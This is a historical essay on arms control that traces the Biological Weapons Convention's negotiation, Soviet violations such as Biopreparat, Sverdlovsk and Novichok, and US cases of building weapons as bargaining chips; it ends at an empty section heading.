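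The American toxin stockpile was small. In December Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff had reported that it held 23,000 cartridges of a lethal toxin, a few hundred pounds of an incapacitating one and small research samples of others. The Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating toxin was worth developing.

The review offered Nixon three options. He could keep the right to develop any toxin, give up toxins produced by bacteria but allow ones that chemists might learn to synthesise, or renounce all toxins and keep only defensive research. DuBridge favoured the middle option because it would look better in public than the first and restrict the Pentagon less than the third. Officials also argued over whether to keep toxins as a bargaining chip, and whether keeping them would look duplicitous.

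In *U.S. Policy on Toxins*, Gerard Smith, the arms control director, argued for renouncing all toxins. He wrote that the United States already had lethal chemical weapons for retaliation, so toxins would add little. He thought keeping them would undermine the credibility of the November announcement, make it harder to win support for the British draft and complicate ratification of the Geneva Protocol. It might also lead other countries to think toxins were worth having. He did not think giving them up would weaken the American position in later talks on chemical weapons, where Washington would still insist on verification. In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins as well.

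Smith expected hypocrisy to damage the United States both at home and abroad. Nixon renounced toxins, so nobody can know whether other governments would have penalised the United States for keeping them. A few years later, fear of looking insincere led British and American officials to join the talks on napalm and landmines, but they kept the weapons because their armies wanted them. Almost nobody in Washington wanted toxins badly, so a moderate risk of embarrassment was enough to make the United States give them up.

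The decision also widened the treaty. The British draft of 1969 covered agents that cause disease "by infection or infestation", which left out toxins. The text the superpowers agreed on two years later banned them. American diplomats probably could not have supported that ban if their own government had been keeping toxins to trade for concessions.

### Moscow changes its position

Despite the American renunciation, the talks stayed deadlocked for another sixteen months. The Soviet Union still insisted on a single treaty for germs and gas, and its allies kept improving their version. In 1970 Poland, also acting for Hungary and Mongolia, presented a safeguards clause for that version to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the new name for the enlarged Geneva committee.

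On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty covering only biological weapons and toxins. In *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*, a memorandum sent to Kissinger the same day, Guhin said the proposal looked very similar to the British draft. He thought Moscow was assuming, among other things, that the United States would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol. The Soviet ambassador had hinted earlier that ratification would make a change of position possible. If Guhin was right, Nixon's offer to join the Protocol, an existing ban on use, may have mattered at least as much as his decision to scrap the weapons. But this was an American official's guess on the day, and the Soviet reasoning may have been different.

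Kissinger, in *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*, recommended a welcoming response because a treaty would bind other countries to a policy that the United States had "already adopted unilaterally", so it had little to lose. He explained that the United States no longer insisted on inspections because useful ones would have to be extraordinarily intrusive, "to us as well as to the USSR", and the weapons were of doubtful value anyway. Every agency therefore accepted a system in which states could only complain to the UN.

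On 5 August the two superpowers submitted identical drafts to the committee, having changed the British text considerably. *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971), a Reuters report in The Press, said some delegates regarded the proposed treaty as the conference's first "true" disarmament measure, because earlier treaties had banned things that nobody had yet done.

| | British draft, July 1969 | Superpowers' draft, August 1971 |
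|---|---|---|
| Toxins | Not covered | Banned |
| Use in war | Banned in all circumstances | No separate ban |
| Research | Banned if aimed at production | No ban |
| Accusation of a germ attack | Secretary-General investigates at the victim's request | Complaint to the Security Council |
| Existing stocks | Three months to destroy or convert | Three months to destroy or convert |

Britain refused to sponsor the new draft, most likely because it no longer included the ban on use or the automatic investigation. Both provisions had been the core of Britain's proposal from the beginning, since Britain saw the treaty as a way to strengthen the Geneva Protocol. The press catalogue in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations* lists a *Financial Times* headline about the refusal on 6 August and shows that Britain and Canada were proposing changes within days. In November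 Greville Janner, a Labour MP, asked ministers to try to restore both provisions at the UN, according to Hansard (1971).

The United States argued that a separate ban on use was unnecessary because states can't use weapons they aren't allowed to have. Janner pointed out that an absolute ban on use would have overridden the reservations to the Geneva Protocol, under which many governments still claimed a right to retaliate with germs. The American argument also holds only if every state obeys the ban on possession. A state that had secretly kept its weapons could still argue that it was entitled to use them in retaliation.

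The loss of the investigation procedure mattered more. Under the British plan, a victim of a germ attack would have got an inquiry without needing the great powers' permission. Under the final treaty, the Security Council decides whether to investigate, so the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain, France and China can each veto an inquiry into themselves or their allies. The superpowers' draft also dropped the promise to help victims. Morocco proposed restoring it in August 1971, and a version survives as Article VII, which also depends on a Security Council decision.

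By late November 1971, British ministers were telling Parliament that they hoped the General Assembly would endorse the treaty (Hansard, 1971). On 16 December the assembly did so by 110 votes to none. France abstained, complaining of inadequate international controls and warning that the treaty might weaken the Geneva Protocol's ban on chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States became its depositaries, the governments that keep the text and receive ratifications.

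The convention could not take effect until the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all ratified it. The United States took almost three years, delayed by its insistence on keeping some chemical agents. The State Department had hoped that Nixon's renunciation would lead the Senate to approve both the convention and the Geneva Protocol. But senators would not accept that the protocol allowed tear gas and herbicides in war, and the Pentagon would not give them up. Kissinger told President Ford that this dispute could keep blocking the convention, while Moscow and London waited to ratify alongside Washington. The Senate approved both agreements in December 1974, and the convention came into force the following March.

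### The programme and its abandonment

The American germ programme does not seem to have worked as a bargaining chip in winning Soviet agreement to a ban. Nixon renounced the weapons without asking for anything in return, and Moscow did not accept a separate treaty on them until sixteen months later. There is no sign that Soviet leaders tied their position to the American stockpile. The only American concession their ambassador is known to have requested was ratification of the Geneva Protocol.

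The campaign also did not need a state with germ weapons to start it. Britain had none when it wrote the first paper and the first draft, and it had to overcome objections from the United States, which did have them, before it could publish either. These objections slowed the proposal, but they were about verification, and Zanders gives no indication that the Americans raised them to protect their programme.

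There is a stronger case that the US renunciation helped, though not as strong as the sequence of events suggests. Tucker writes that it led to the "rapid negotiation" of the convention, but this plays down the sixteen months of deadlock. Still, the British draft had made little progress while the United States was undecided about it, and afterwards it had a superpower's support. The renunciation also made possible a treaty with the same rules for every country. If Washington had kept its stocks, it would presumably have wanted a treaty that let it keep them, like the one on nuclear weapons, and countries such as India would have objected, as they did to the nuclear treaty.

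Having had a programme may have made the renunciation more impressive. Destroying a large arsenal is better evidence of a government's intentions than never having had one, and a government's judgement that a weapon isn't worth having is more credible if it has built that weapon. This is the best argument that the programme itself helped the treaty. But the judgement Nixon announced did not match what the army had learned from its trials, so the programme gave his claim authority without much evidence to support it. Any such benefit also came from ending the programme, and there is no reason to think that a larger stockpile or five more years of production would have produced a better treaty.

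Renouncing the weapons first also weakened the American position on verification. In 1968, when the United States still had the weapons, it threatened to oppose any treaty without verification. In 1971, after it had renounced them, it accepted a treaty without it. A government that has already promised to disarm gains from almost any promise the other side makes, so it has less reason to hold out for one it can check. Still, if Nixon had kept the stockpile as a bargaining chip until Moscow accepted inspections, he might only have prolonged the deadlock, because Moscow had consistently refused intrusive inspections and American officials did not want them at home either.

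The writer Ed Regis, whose history of the American programme Tucker was reviewing, calls Nixon's decision "one of the grandest failures in recent political history" because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and kept its programme. Tucker replies that many more countries would probably have sought germ weapons if the United States had not discredited them. Neither claim is easy to prove. Regis is right that the renunciation did not change what the Soviet Union did, but it may still have affected the dozens of states that were not committed to such weapons and lacked a superpower's resources to hide them.

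The president's advisers thought the United States could do without germ weapons, few soldiers defended them, and the main objections to the ban came from people who wanted a wider one. The same governments were discussing chemical weapons in the same committee in the same years. Public anger about chemical weapons was greater, but the Pentagon wanted them, and the United States refused to give them up. This suggests that a weapon's value to its owner mattered more than the strength of the campaign against it.

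But "little use" was the judgement of the United States, which had a huge nuclear arsenal and chemical weapons too. The Soviet Union also had both and reached the opposite conclusion. American officials were also less demanding because they thought the weapons were of "questionable utility", and they accepted a complaints procedure as adequate. So germ weapons were easy to ban on paper partly because Washington didn't think it would matter much if somebody cheated. For chemical weapons, the parties to the 1972 convention promised only to keep negotiating, and they took another two decades to agree on a ban.

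## What happened when a state signed a ban and secretly kept building?

The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention from the beginning, although it was one of the treaty's three depositaries. According to Leitenberg's testimony to a committee of the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Communist leadership approved a massive expansion of the germ programme at the end of 1971. In March of that year, Moscow had dropped its objections to a separate treaty on germ weapons. Until the convention came into force in 1975, the expansion broke only the duty not to defeat the purpose of a treaty one has signed. After that it violated the treaty itself, and it went on for at least seventeen years.

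Most of the evidence about the Soviet biological weapons programme comes from scientists who worked in it. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen of them, and dozens of other people, for their 900-page history, published in 2012. But the scientists who talked came from the civilian side and lacked the clearance to know why leaders made their decisions. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) points out that the officers who ran the military side have only issued denials. So historians know much more about what the programme did than about why it existed.

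### A weapons programme with a civilian cover

A secret decree of 1971 started the new programme, and another in 1973 created Biopreparat, an enterprise that made real medicines and veterinary products as cover for weapons work. The Ministry of Defence paid for Biopreparat and supplied most of its staff. The Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture also had institutes in the programme. In *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, Smithson counts 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff, of whom roughly 30,000 worked for Biopreparat and 10,000 on diseases of crops and livestock. She has visited 16 of the sites, but her staff numbers rely partly on defectors' estimates.

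Several factories were ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year if a major war seemed likely. Leitenberg found no evidence of a missile that could carry the weapons to the American mainland, so the likely targets were Western Europe and China.

Recruits often thought they were joining ordinary research. According to Smithson, those who reached the second level of secrecy were told they were helping to defend the country against an aggressive American programme, and they learned that the work was offensive only when they reached the third. Almost nobody knew about the whole programme. Zilinskas thinks it had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal.

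### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, maintenance staff at a military germ facility in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, failed to replace a filter, and anthrax spores drifted over the neighbourhood. At least 68 people died. According to Wampler and Blanton's *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001), an émigré newspaper in Frankfurt carried the first reports that October, and in March 1980 the Soviet news agency TASS answered American accusations by blaming tainted meat.

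The tainted-meat explanation was plausible. Anthrax occurs naturally in the region, and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had given Kissinger studies critical of germ weapons, examined the intelligence at the CIA's request and doubted the American account. The Reagan administration was also accusing Soviet allies of using a fungal poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, a charge that investigators including Meselson found unsubstantiated. The administration was making one true accusation and one it couldn't support, and outsiders couldn't tell which was which. In 1989 Meselson told the Senate that the evidence favoured the Soviet explanation.

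Foreign investigators could not visit Sverdlovsk until 1992. Meselson's team then saw autopsy slides showing that victims had inhaled anthrax spores, and mapped nearly all the victims to a narrow strip downwind of the military compound. Meselson published these findings in 1994, but still thought the leak might have been small enough to come from defensive research, which the convention allows. American weapons experts scoffed at his estimate of the leak's size, and Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, said the compound had been producing anthrax on an industrial scale.

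### Defectors and an admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the Soviet programme to British officials. Internal papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that in January 1990 the Soviet Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information with the United States. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that an exchange would contradict every earlier Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew its wording the next day.

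In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors formally protested against the Soviet biological weapons programme. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, responded by sending Gorbachev a misleading summary. In August, the talking points that the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had for his American counterpart included "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when Western leaders and senior officials pressed Moscow to close the programme. He is certain that Gorbachev was lying when he denied the programme, whereas Hoffman finds Gorbachev's role before the May protest unclear. Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they arrived.

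Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, was the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and believed the army and the KGB had deceived him. In February 1992 he told President Bush that the American accusations were correct, and in May he said so publicly. He also banned the programme by decree, but the officers who had run it stayed in their posts. That September Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its military germ laboratories. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996, and three Defence Ministry institutes remained closed to outsiders. American and European aid did open the Biopreparat and agriculture sites and convert them to civilian work. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials have again denied that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme.

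### Why Moscow kept building

One explanation is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans had not really stopped. The KGB told the scientists so in mandatory briefings. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured the former American germ laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. But the decree was already a year old, and Zilinskas believes the heads of Soviet intelligence knew that the American programme had closed. There is strong evidence that the American threat kept staff at work, but only weak evidence that it motivated the leadership.

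American deception may have encouraged the Soviet belief that the American germ programme had continued in secret. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and germ research. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they continued the deception, using a double agent to report that a secret germ programme was still running. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

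Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception operation "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They thought it might have led the Soviets to expand their work on anthrax, the Bangor Daily News reported in *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both statements can be true, since false reports could enlarge one part of a programme that would have gone ahead anyway. Leitenberg relied on interviews with former officials and on Central Committee papers that never mention the deception, but the papers start in 1986, so their omission of it is weak evidence about 1971. The messages reached Moscow while the leadership was deciding, but nobody has found a Soviet document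 or witness that connects them to the decision.

The best-supported explanation for the Soviet programme is that powerful insiders wanted it. By the late 1960s Soviet biology was far behind the West's, and some in the Defence Ministry thought germ weapons were pointless for a country with a growing nuclear arsenal. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist, argued that the new techniques of genetic engineering had military uses. Former colleagues credit him with saying that the Central Committee would never pay for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon, though the quotation may be apocryphal. Yefim Smirnov, the general who ran the existing programme, backed him. Nearly all the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the decisive advocate, but scientists may overrate a fellow scientist's influence. A recent director of his old institute has also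 praised him for winning over the leadership, though in the name of "biosecurity". The General Staff had its own reason to agree, because an enemy would have no defence against a weapon it didn't know about.

The absence of inspection made the secret program possible. Leitenberg writes that the superpowers removed on-site verification from the British draft, but the provision they dropped was for investigating germ attacks. It would not have exposed a hidden factory, and nobody was proposing a system that would have. Zilinskas lists the good chance of keeping the secret among six reasons for the Soviet decision. The lack of inspection can't have been the motive, because the United States faced the same lack and closed its factories. But the treaty did make cheating more rewarding, because it let the Soviet Union build while others held back, which was the best outcome for a state in the earlier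 two-state example.

### The treaty after the disclosures

The Soviet disclosures and the discovery of an Iraqi germ programme after the 1991 Gulf War persuaded many governments that the convention needed inspections. Negotiations on an inspection protocol began in 1995, and by spring 2001 their chairman had a complete text. It would have required governments to declare certain laboratories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the text in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheater and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American defensive research.

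Supporters and opponents of inspections could both cite the Soviet case, which showed that a state would cheat if nobody checked, but also that weapons work could hide inside institutes that made real medicines. Smithson thinks Iraq settles the argument, because UN inspectors there forced the government to admit a programme concealed among civilian plants. But those inspectors had powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country and that no government would grant voluntarily. The United States was also reluctant because of its own secret work. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials called this defensive work, of the kind Nixon's secret instructions had permitted, but an inspector might have disagreed.

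Accusations that a state is breaking the ban still go unresolved. Since 2021 the State Department has stated in its annual compliance reports that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies. Russia in turn accuses the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. In 2022 Russia became the first state to complain to the Security Council under the convention, but only China joined it in voting for an investigation. Britain, France and the United States, each of which had a veto, voted against, and ten members abstained.

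In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI system for verification. The parties have had a working group on strengthening the treaty since 2022, with compliance and verification among its seven subjects. After its August 2026 session, the group had five negotiating days left before it had to report to a 2027 review conference, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates were closer to agreeing on a body to follow scientific developments but still disagreed about controls on exports of biological materials. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover threats to agriculture, where the Soviet programme employed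 thousands. On 7 December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, reminded the group that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

### Nerve agents outside the lists

Moscow also hid weapons from the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the inspections that the germ treaty lacks. Through the 1980s, while diplomats in Geneva drafted the convention, Soviet chemists were developing a family of nerve agents now known as Novichok ("newcomer"). In April 1987 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped making chemical weapons, and that August Shevardnadze accepted inspections on demand with no right of refusal. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed the agents, said the work continued. He and a colleague described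 it in a Russian newspaper in September 1992, just after the negotiators had finished the treaty. The authorities arrested him for revealing state secrets and dropped the case in 1994. Russia now says the programme never existed.

The treaty bans every toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the treaty's lists. The lists, called schedules, determine what governments must routinely report and which sites inspectors routinely visit. Schedule 1 covers known warfare agents and close relatives with few peaceful uses, Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declared sites and watch governments destroy their stocks. A party can also demand an inspection anywhere in another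 party's territory, which the organisation's executive council can block only by a three-quarters vote.

Novichok agents were illegal for Russia from 1997, when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it had to declare any it held. But routine verification relied on the convention's lists of chemicals and on each government's own declarations, and the new agents appeared in neither. Negotiators could not have listed chemicals they had not heard of. Governments that learned about the agents later had a reason to stay quiet, because others could learn from a published list what to make. In 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers still reported that they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed.

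In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, attackers used a Novichok agent on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. In November 2019 the treaty's members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, approving one proposal from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and another from Russia. This first expansion of the treaty's lists took effect in June 2020. The members' decision came 27 years after Mirzayanov's article, although the treaty has a quicker procedure for technical changes like this than for ordinary amendments. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the Salisbury agent and the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq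 Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

### Hidden and open building

Building a weapon secretly damages trust in a treaty more than building it openly. When other governments know about a weapon, they can refuse to sign, demand equal terms, or insist on watching its destruction, as inspectors did with Russia's declared chemical weapons. A secret programme denies them these options and makes later promises harder to believe. Yeltsin's admission might have settled the matter if outsiders could have checked that the work had stopped, but they couldn't, and his successors withdrew the admission.

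Building a weapon openly does more harm to a treaty's fairness and membership than building it in secret, as India's refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed. The Soviet Union hid its germ weapons and claimed no exemption for them. It therefore could not use them to deter an enemy, and it gave other governments no excuse to demand an exemption of their own. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, counts 189 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention today, and none has ever withdrawn.

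The treaty also survived because the cheating did the other parties little harm. The United States still had its nuclear weapons and had already decided that germ weapons were not worth having. The Soviet Union never used its germ weapons against another country in a war, and it no longer existed by the time most governments learned of them. A ban on a weapon that could decide a war might not survive a similar discovery. The chemical treaty had more protection, because its basic prohibition already covered agents unknown to its drafters, and its members could change the lists once they learned of them.

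## Does building a weapon first give a state something to trade?

Some governments build a weapon openly and offer to stop if their rivals accept limits too. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from the United States, which has tried it repeatedly and opened many of its archives.

### The case for arming first

Cooper compares arms talks to selling a house, where sellers who let the buyer know they are desperate get a poor price. He thinks Barack Obama, Donald Trump in his first term and Joe Biden all made this mistake when they urged Russia and China to negotiate. In his account, a nuclear power accepts a draw only when it is convinced that it can't get ahead and stay there, and an American building programme is supposed to convince it of that.

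Cooper also thinks disarmament groups put the steps in the wrong order. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, proposed that Washington promise to build no new short-range nuclear weapons, withdraw the ones it keeps in Europe, and then negotiate with Moscow, which has at least ten times as many. He objects that the promise and the withdrawal are what Washington would have to trade.

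The history of proposals to freeze both superpowers' nuclear forces supports the view that a government's position depends on whether it is ahead. In 1967 the United States had far more nuclear weapons but feared it was behind in missile defence. President Johnson proposed that both sides freeze their offensive forces and give up missile defence, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had more weapons and feared American progress on missile defence. Moscow then favoured a freeze, and President Reagan opposed it because it would lock in the Soviet lead. Governments like limits that preserve their advantage, but a state that catches up won't necessarily get a treaty.

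The second Trump administration has adopted much of Cooper's reasoning. According to the Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, Secretary of State Marco Rubio treats the "end of unilateral restraint" as a precondition for serious arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The evidence that arming first helps in negotiations comes from older agreements.

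### Unfinished warships, 1921

In 1921 the United States was building thirteen battleships and battlecruisers and had recently launched two more battleships. Britain was building four giant ships, and Japan had just launched the *Mutsu*, the largest battleship in the world. On 12 November Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, opened a conference of the main naval powers in Washington. The delegates expected a formality, but Hughes offered to scrap all fifteen new American ships, some of them more than 60 per cent complete, and fifteen old ones. The government had already spent about $330 million on the new ships. The thirty ships came to 845,740 tons, according to The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*.

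Hughes asked Britain and Japan for comparable cuts and proposed that nobody build a large warship for ten years. His offer was conditional, since he said that no naval power should be "expected to make these sacrifices alone" (Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921, the official text of the speeches). Within three months the conference agreed on a treaty that kept most of his plan. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, and in return the Americans finished two of their ships and the British built two new ones.

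The Washington Conference fits the bargaining-chip argument better than any other case, because states quickly traded actual ships for actual cuts. But each government also had its own reasons to save money. *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994) describes a Britain weakened by four years of war, with labour unrest at home and revolts in Ireland and India. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* says domestic pressures shaped the talks in all three capitals. *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race* (Hayes, 1974) doubts that anyone gave up much. Congress was unlikely to pay for the whole American programme, many of the ships Britain scrapped were obsolete, and Japan accepted a ceiling well above the size of its existing fleet.

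The American programme had also created part of the problem that the treaty solved, since the British feared a race with a richer country. But the United States had begun the ships during the First World War because it wanted them, not as bargaining chips, and Hughes offered to scrap fifteen old ships as well as cancel the new ones. The limits held until the mid-1930s, though the political scientist Hedley Bull later pointed out that they encouraged navies to work on aircraft carriers and submarines instead.

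### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

After Moscow rejected Johnson's proposal, his administration went ahead with a limited missile defence. Richard Nixon renamed it Safeguard in 1969 and moved it from cities to missile and bomber bases. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) shows that Nixon wanted the money from Congress partly as leverage to stop the Soviet Union from adding more long-range missiles. The Senate approved it in August 1969 only with the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

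In May 1971, after a long deadlock, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the outline of a deal. A permanent treaty would limit missile defence, Moscow's main concern, and a five-year agreement would freeze the number of offensive missile launchers, Washington's main concern. Nixon signed both in May 1972. The Soviet Union kept about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States about 1,050. The United States completed one Safeguard base and soon closed it because it wasn't worth the cost.

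Woolf doubts that Safeguard caused the Soviet change of mind. Soviet leaders probably knew how close the Senate vote had been, and may have had their own doubts about missile defence. Later archival work supports her point about Soviet doubts. According to *Negotiating Primacy*, a Soviet scientific committee had concluded by October 1967 that a national missile defence was infeasible, and the government stopped its project. That was more than a year before Nixon announced Safeguard. After the first round of talks, in November 1969, Moscow decided it would do better to limit such systems by agreement.

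The Soviet conclusion explains why Moscow lost little by giving up missile defence, but not why it was willing to freeze its missile launchers to stop an American system it thought couldn't work. It may have feared that American engineers would succeed where its own had failed. An American programme therefore probably mattered, though research alone might have been enough. Hayes again thinks both sides gave up little. Congress was unlikely to pay for more missile defence, and the Soviet Union seems to have wanted to test a new generation of missiles more than to build extra launchers for the old ones.

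### Missiles in Europe

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit any capital in Western Europe. On 12 December 1979 NATO announced that the United States would station in Europe almost 600 missiles that could reach Soviet territory. Deployment would not start until 1983, to leave time for negotiations. According to Brookings (2016), the decision was meant to gain leverage in the talks and, if they failed, to fill a perceived gap in NATO's nuclear options.

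In the early talks, before any of the American missiles existed, Moscow offered to stop adding SS-20s if NATO cancelled its whole deployment. Moscow would have kept the SS-20s it already had. Reagan's zero option of November 1981 would have required it to scrap all of them. Two years of compromise proposals produced no agreement. When the first American missiles arrived in November 1983, the Soviet negotiators walked out of these talks and the parallel talks on long-range weapons.

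In January 1985 the Soviets agreed to return to the talks, which resumed in March, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power. He conceded one point after another between October 1986 and mid-1987. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union about twice as many. Woolf puts the Soviet total at about 1,750, while the figure usually cited is 1,846.

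Woolf points out that the deployment's first effect was to end the talks. The Soviet leadership refused to negotiate in 1983 but signed a treaty in 1987, when it faced the same missiles. The difference was Gorbachev, who wanted to reform the economy and needed calmer relations abroad. Woolf concludes that his arrival mattered at least as much as the missiles, which would not have been enough without him.

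Cooper answers that Moscow had already agreed to return to the talks two months before Gorbachev took office. American officials he interviewed recalled that the Soviet side "began to get serious in 1985", once it saw that protests had not split NATO. Elaine Bunn, who worked on the talks, called the deployments "absolutely essential". Cooper also stresses that the Soviet Union eventually accepted what Reagan had proposed.

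The Soviet return in January 1985 is good evidence that the walkout had failed, but agreeing to talk is a much smaller step than agreeing to scrap the missiles. The new talks also covered space weapons, because Moscow was alarmed by the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile shield Reagan had announced in 1983. Moscow may have come back mainly to stop SDI. Officials who carried out a policy also have reason to remember it as decisive.

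The final terms matched Reagan's offer, which shows that the Soviet side moved, but not why. Gorbachev made large concessions in other areas without getting anything in return. In December 1988, for example, he announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 men in the Soviet armed forces. He might therefore have reduced the SS-20s anyway. But without American missiles to remove, he would have had less to show his generals for scrapping the whole force. The American missiles probably did more to determine the terms of the treaty than to make him want one. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, citing Russia's deployment of banned cruise missiles.

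### The MX and START

The MX was a land-based missile designed to carry up to twelve accurate warheads. The Reagan administration said it needed the missile to match the SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, and to use in bargaining at the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), which opened in 1982. Congress was reluctant to fund the MX because nobody had found a way to base it that was both safe from attack and acceptable to the public. In December 1982 the House of Representatives voted to cut the production money.

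In April 1983, a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, rescued the MX missile program. It recommended putting 100 missiles in ordinary silos, where Soviet missiles could destroy them, and justified this partly by their value as a bargaining chip. Congress funded fewer.

The Soviet position in START then changed in stages. The dates in the table come from *Negotiating Primacy*.

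| Date | Soviet move | American response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1985 | Accepts a 50 per cent cut in long-range weapons in principle | Gives up nothing significant on SDI |
| October 1986 | Agrees to cut its SS-18s from 308 to 154 | Slightly raises some of the warhead limits it had proposed |
| December 1987 | Accepts a ceiling of 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles | Had proposed 4,800 |
| September 1989 | Stops making the treaty depend on new limits on space weapons | Refuses to negotiate on which SDI tests are allowed |

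The United States did not trade the MX for any of these moves, and the treaty the two sides signed in July 1991 did not restrain the programme. Woolf adds that American defence spending rose by 34 per cent between 1981 and 1986 without producing progress, and that the talks took nine years. In the last of those years, the new American weapons slowed the talks because negotiators had to agree on how to count each one.

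Her argument about timing is slightly too simple. The first big Soviet concession came in 1985, before spending levelled off, and a rival may respond to a weapon years after Congress pays for it. The nine years also include more than a year without talks, because of the walkout over the missiles in Europe. But those missiles were one of the bargaining chips, so the delay still counts against the strategy.

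Cooper tells the story as a success. START halved the Soviet force of heavy missiles, after which the United States cut back the MX and cancelled two mobile missiles it had been developing. But START did not require those cancellations, which President George H. W. Bush announced in September 1991 and January 1992, as the Soviet Union was collapsing. The build-up may have put pressure on Moscow, but a trade would require the builder to give up the weapon in return for something.

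The United States did offer the MX in START II, which it signed with Russia in January 1993 after less than a year of talks. The treaty would have banned all land-based missiles with more than one warhead, including the MX and Russia's SS-18. By then the Pentagon had lost interest in the MX. Woolf calls this an unambiguous case of negotiating from strength, but the treaty never came into force. Many Russians thought its terms suited only the Americans, and Russia formally abandoned it in 2002, when the United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defence. Russia kept its SS-18s and began work on a successor with ten warheads.

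### Binary chemical weapons

The United States had not made chemical weapons since 1969 but still held roughly 30,000 tons. In the 1980s the army wanted new "binary" shells, in which two less dangerous chemicals would mix in flight to form a nerve agent. In 1983 George Bush, then vice president, twice broke ties in the Senate in favour of producing them. In April 1984 he went to Geneva and presented an American draft treaty to ban all chemical weapons, with inspections of suspect sites at short notice. Congress approved production with conditions in 1985, and the first binary shells were completed in December 1987.

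By then Gorbachev had already announced an end to Soviet production, in April of that year, and accepted inspections on demand, in August. These concessions came after the United States decided to build the shells but before it had built any. Supporters of the programme can argue that the decision was enough. But in the same months Gorbachev was also accepting American inspectors at missile sites, and a general change in Soviet policy explains the concessions at least as well. The United States also had a large old stockpile that it could have traded, so this is a weak case for the argument. In June 1990 the two countries agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks, and the United States ended the binary programme.

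### Serious enough to buy, cheap enough to sell

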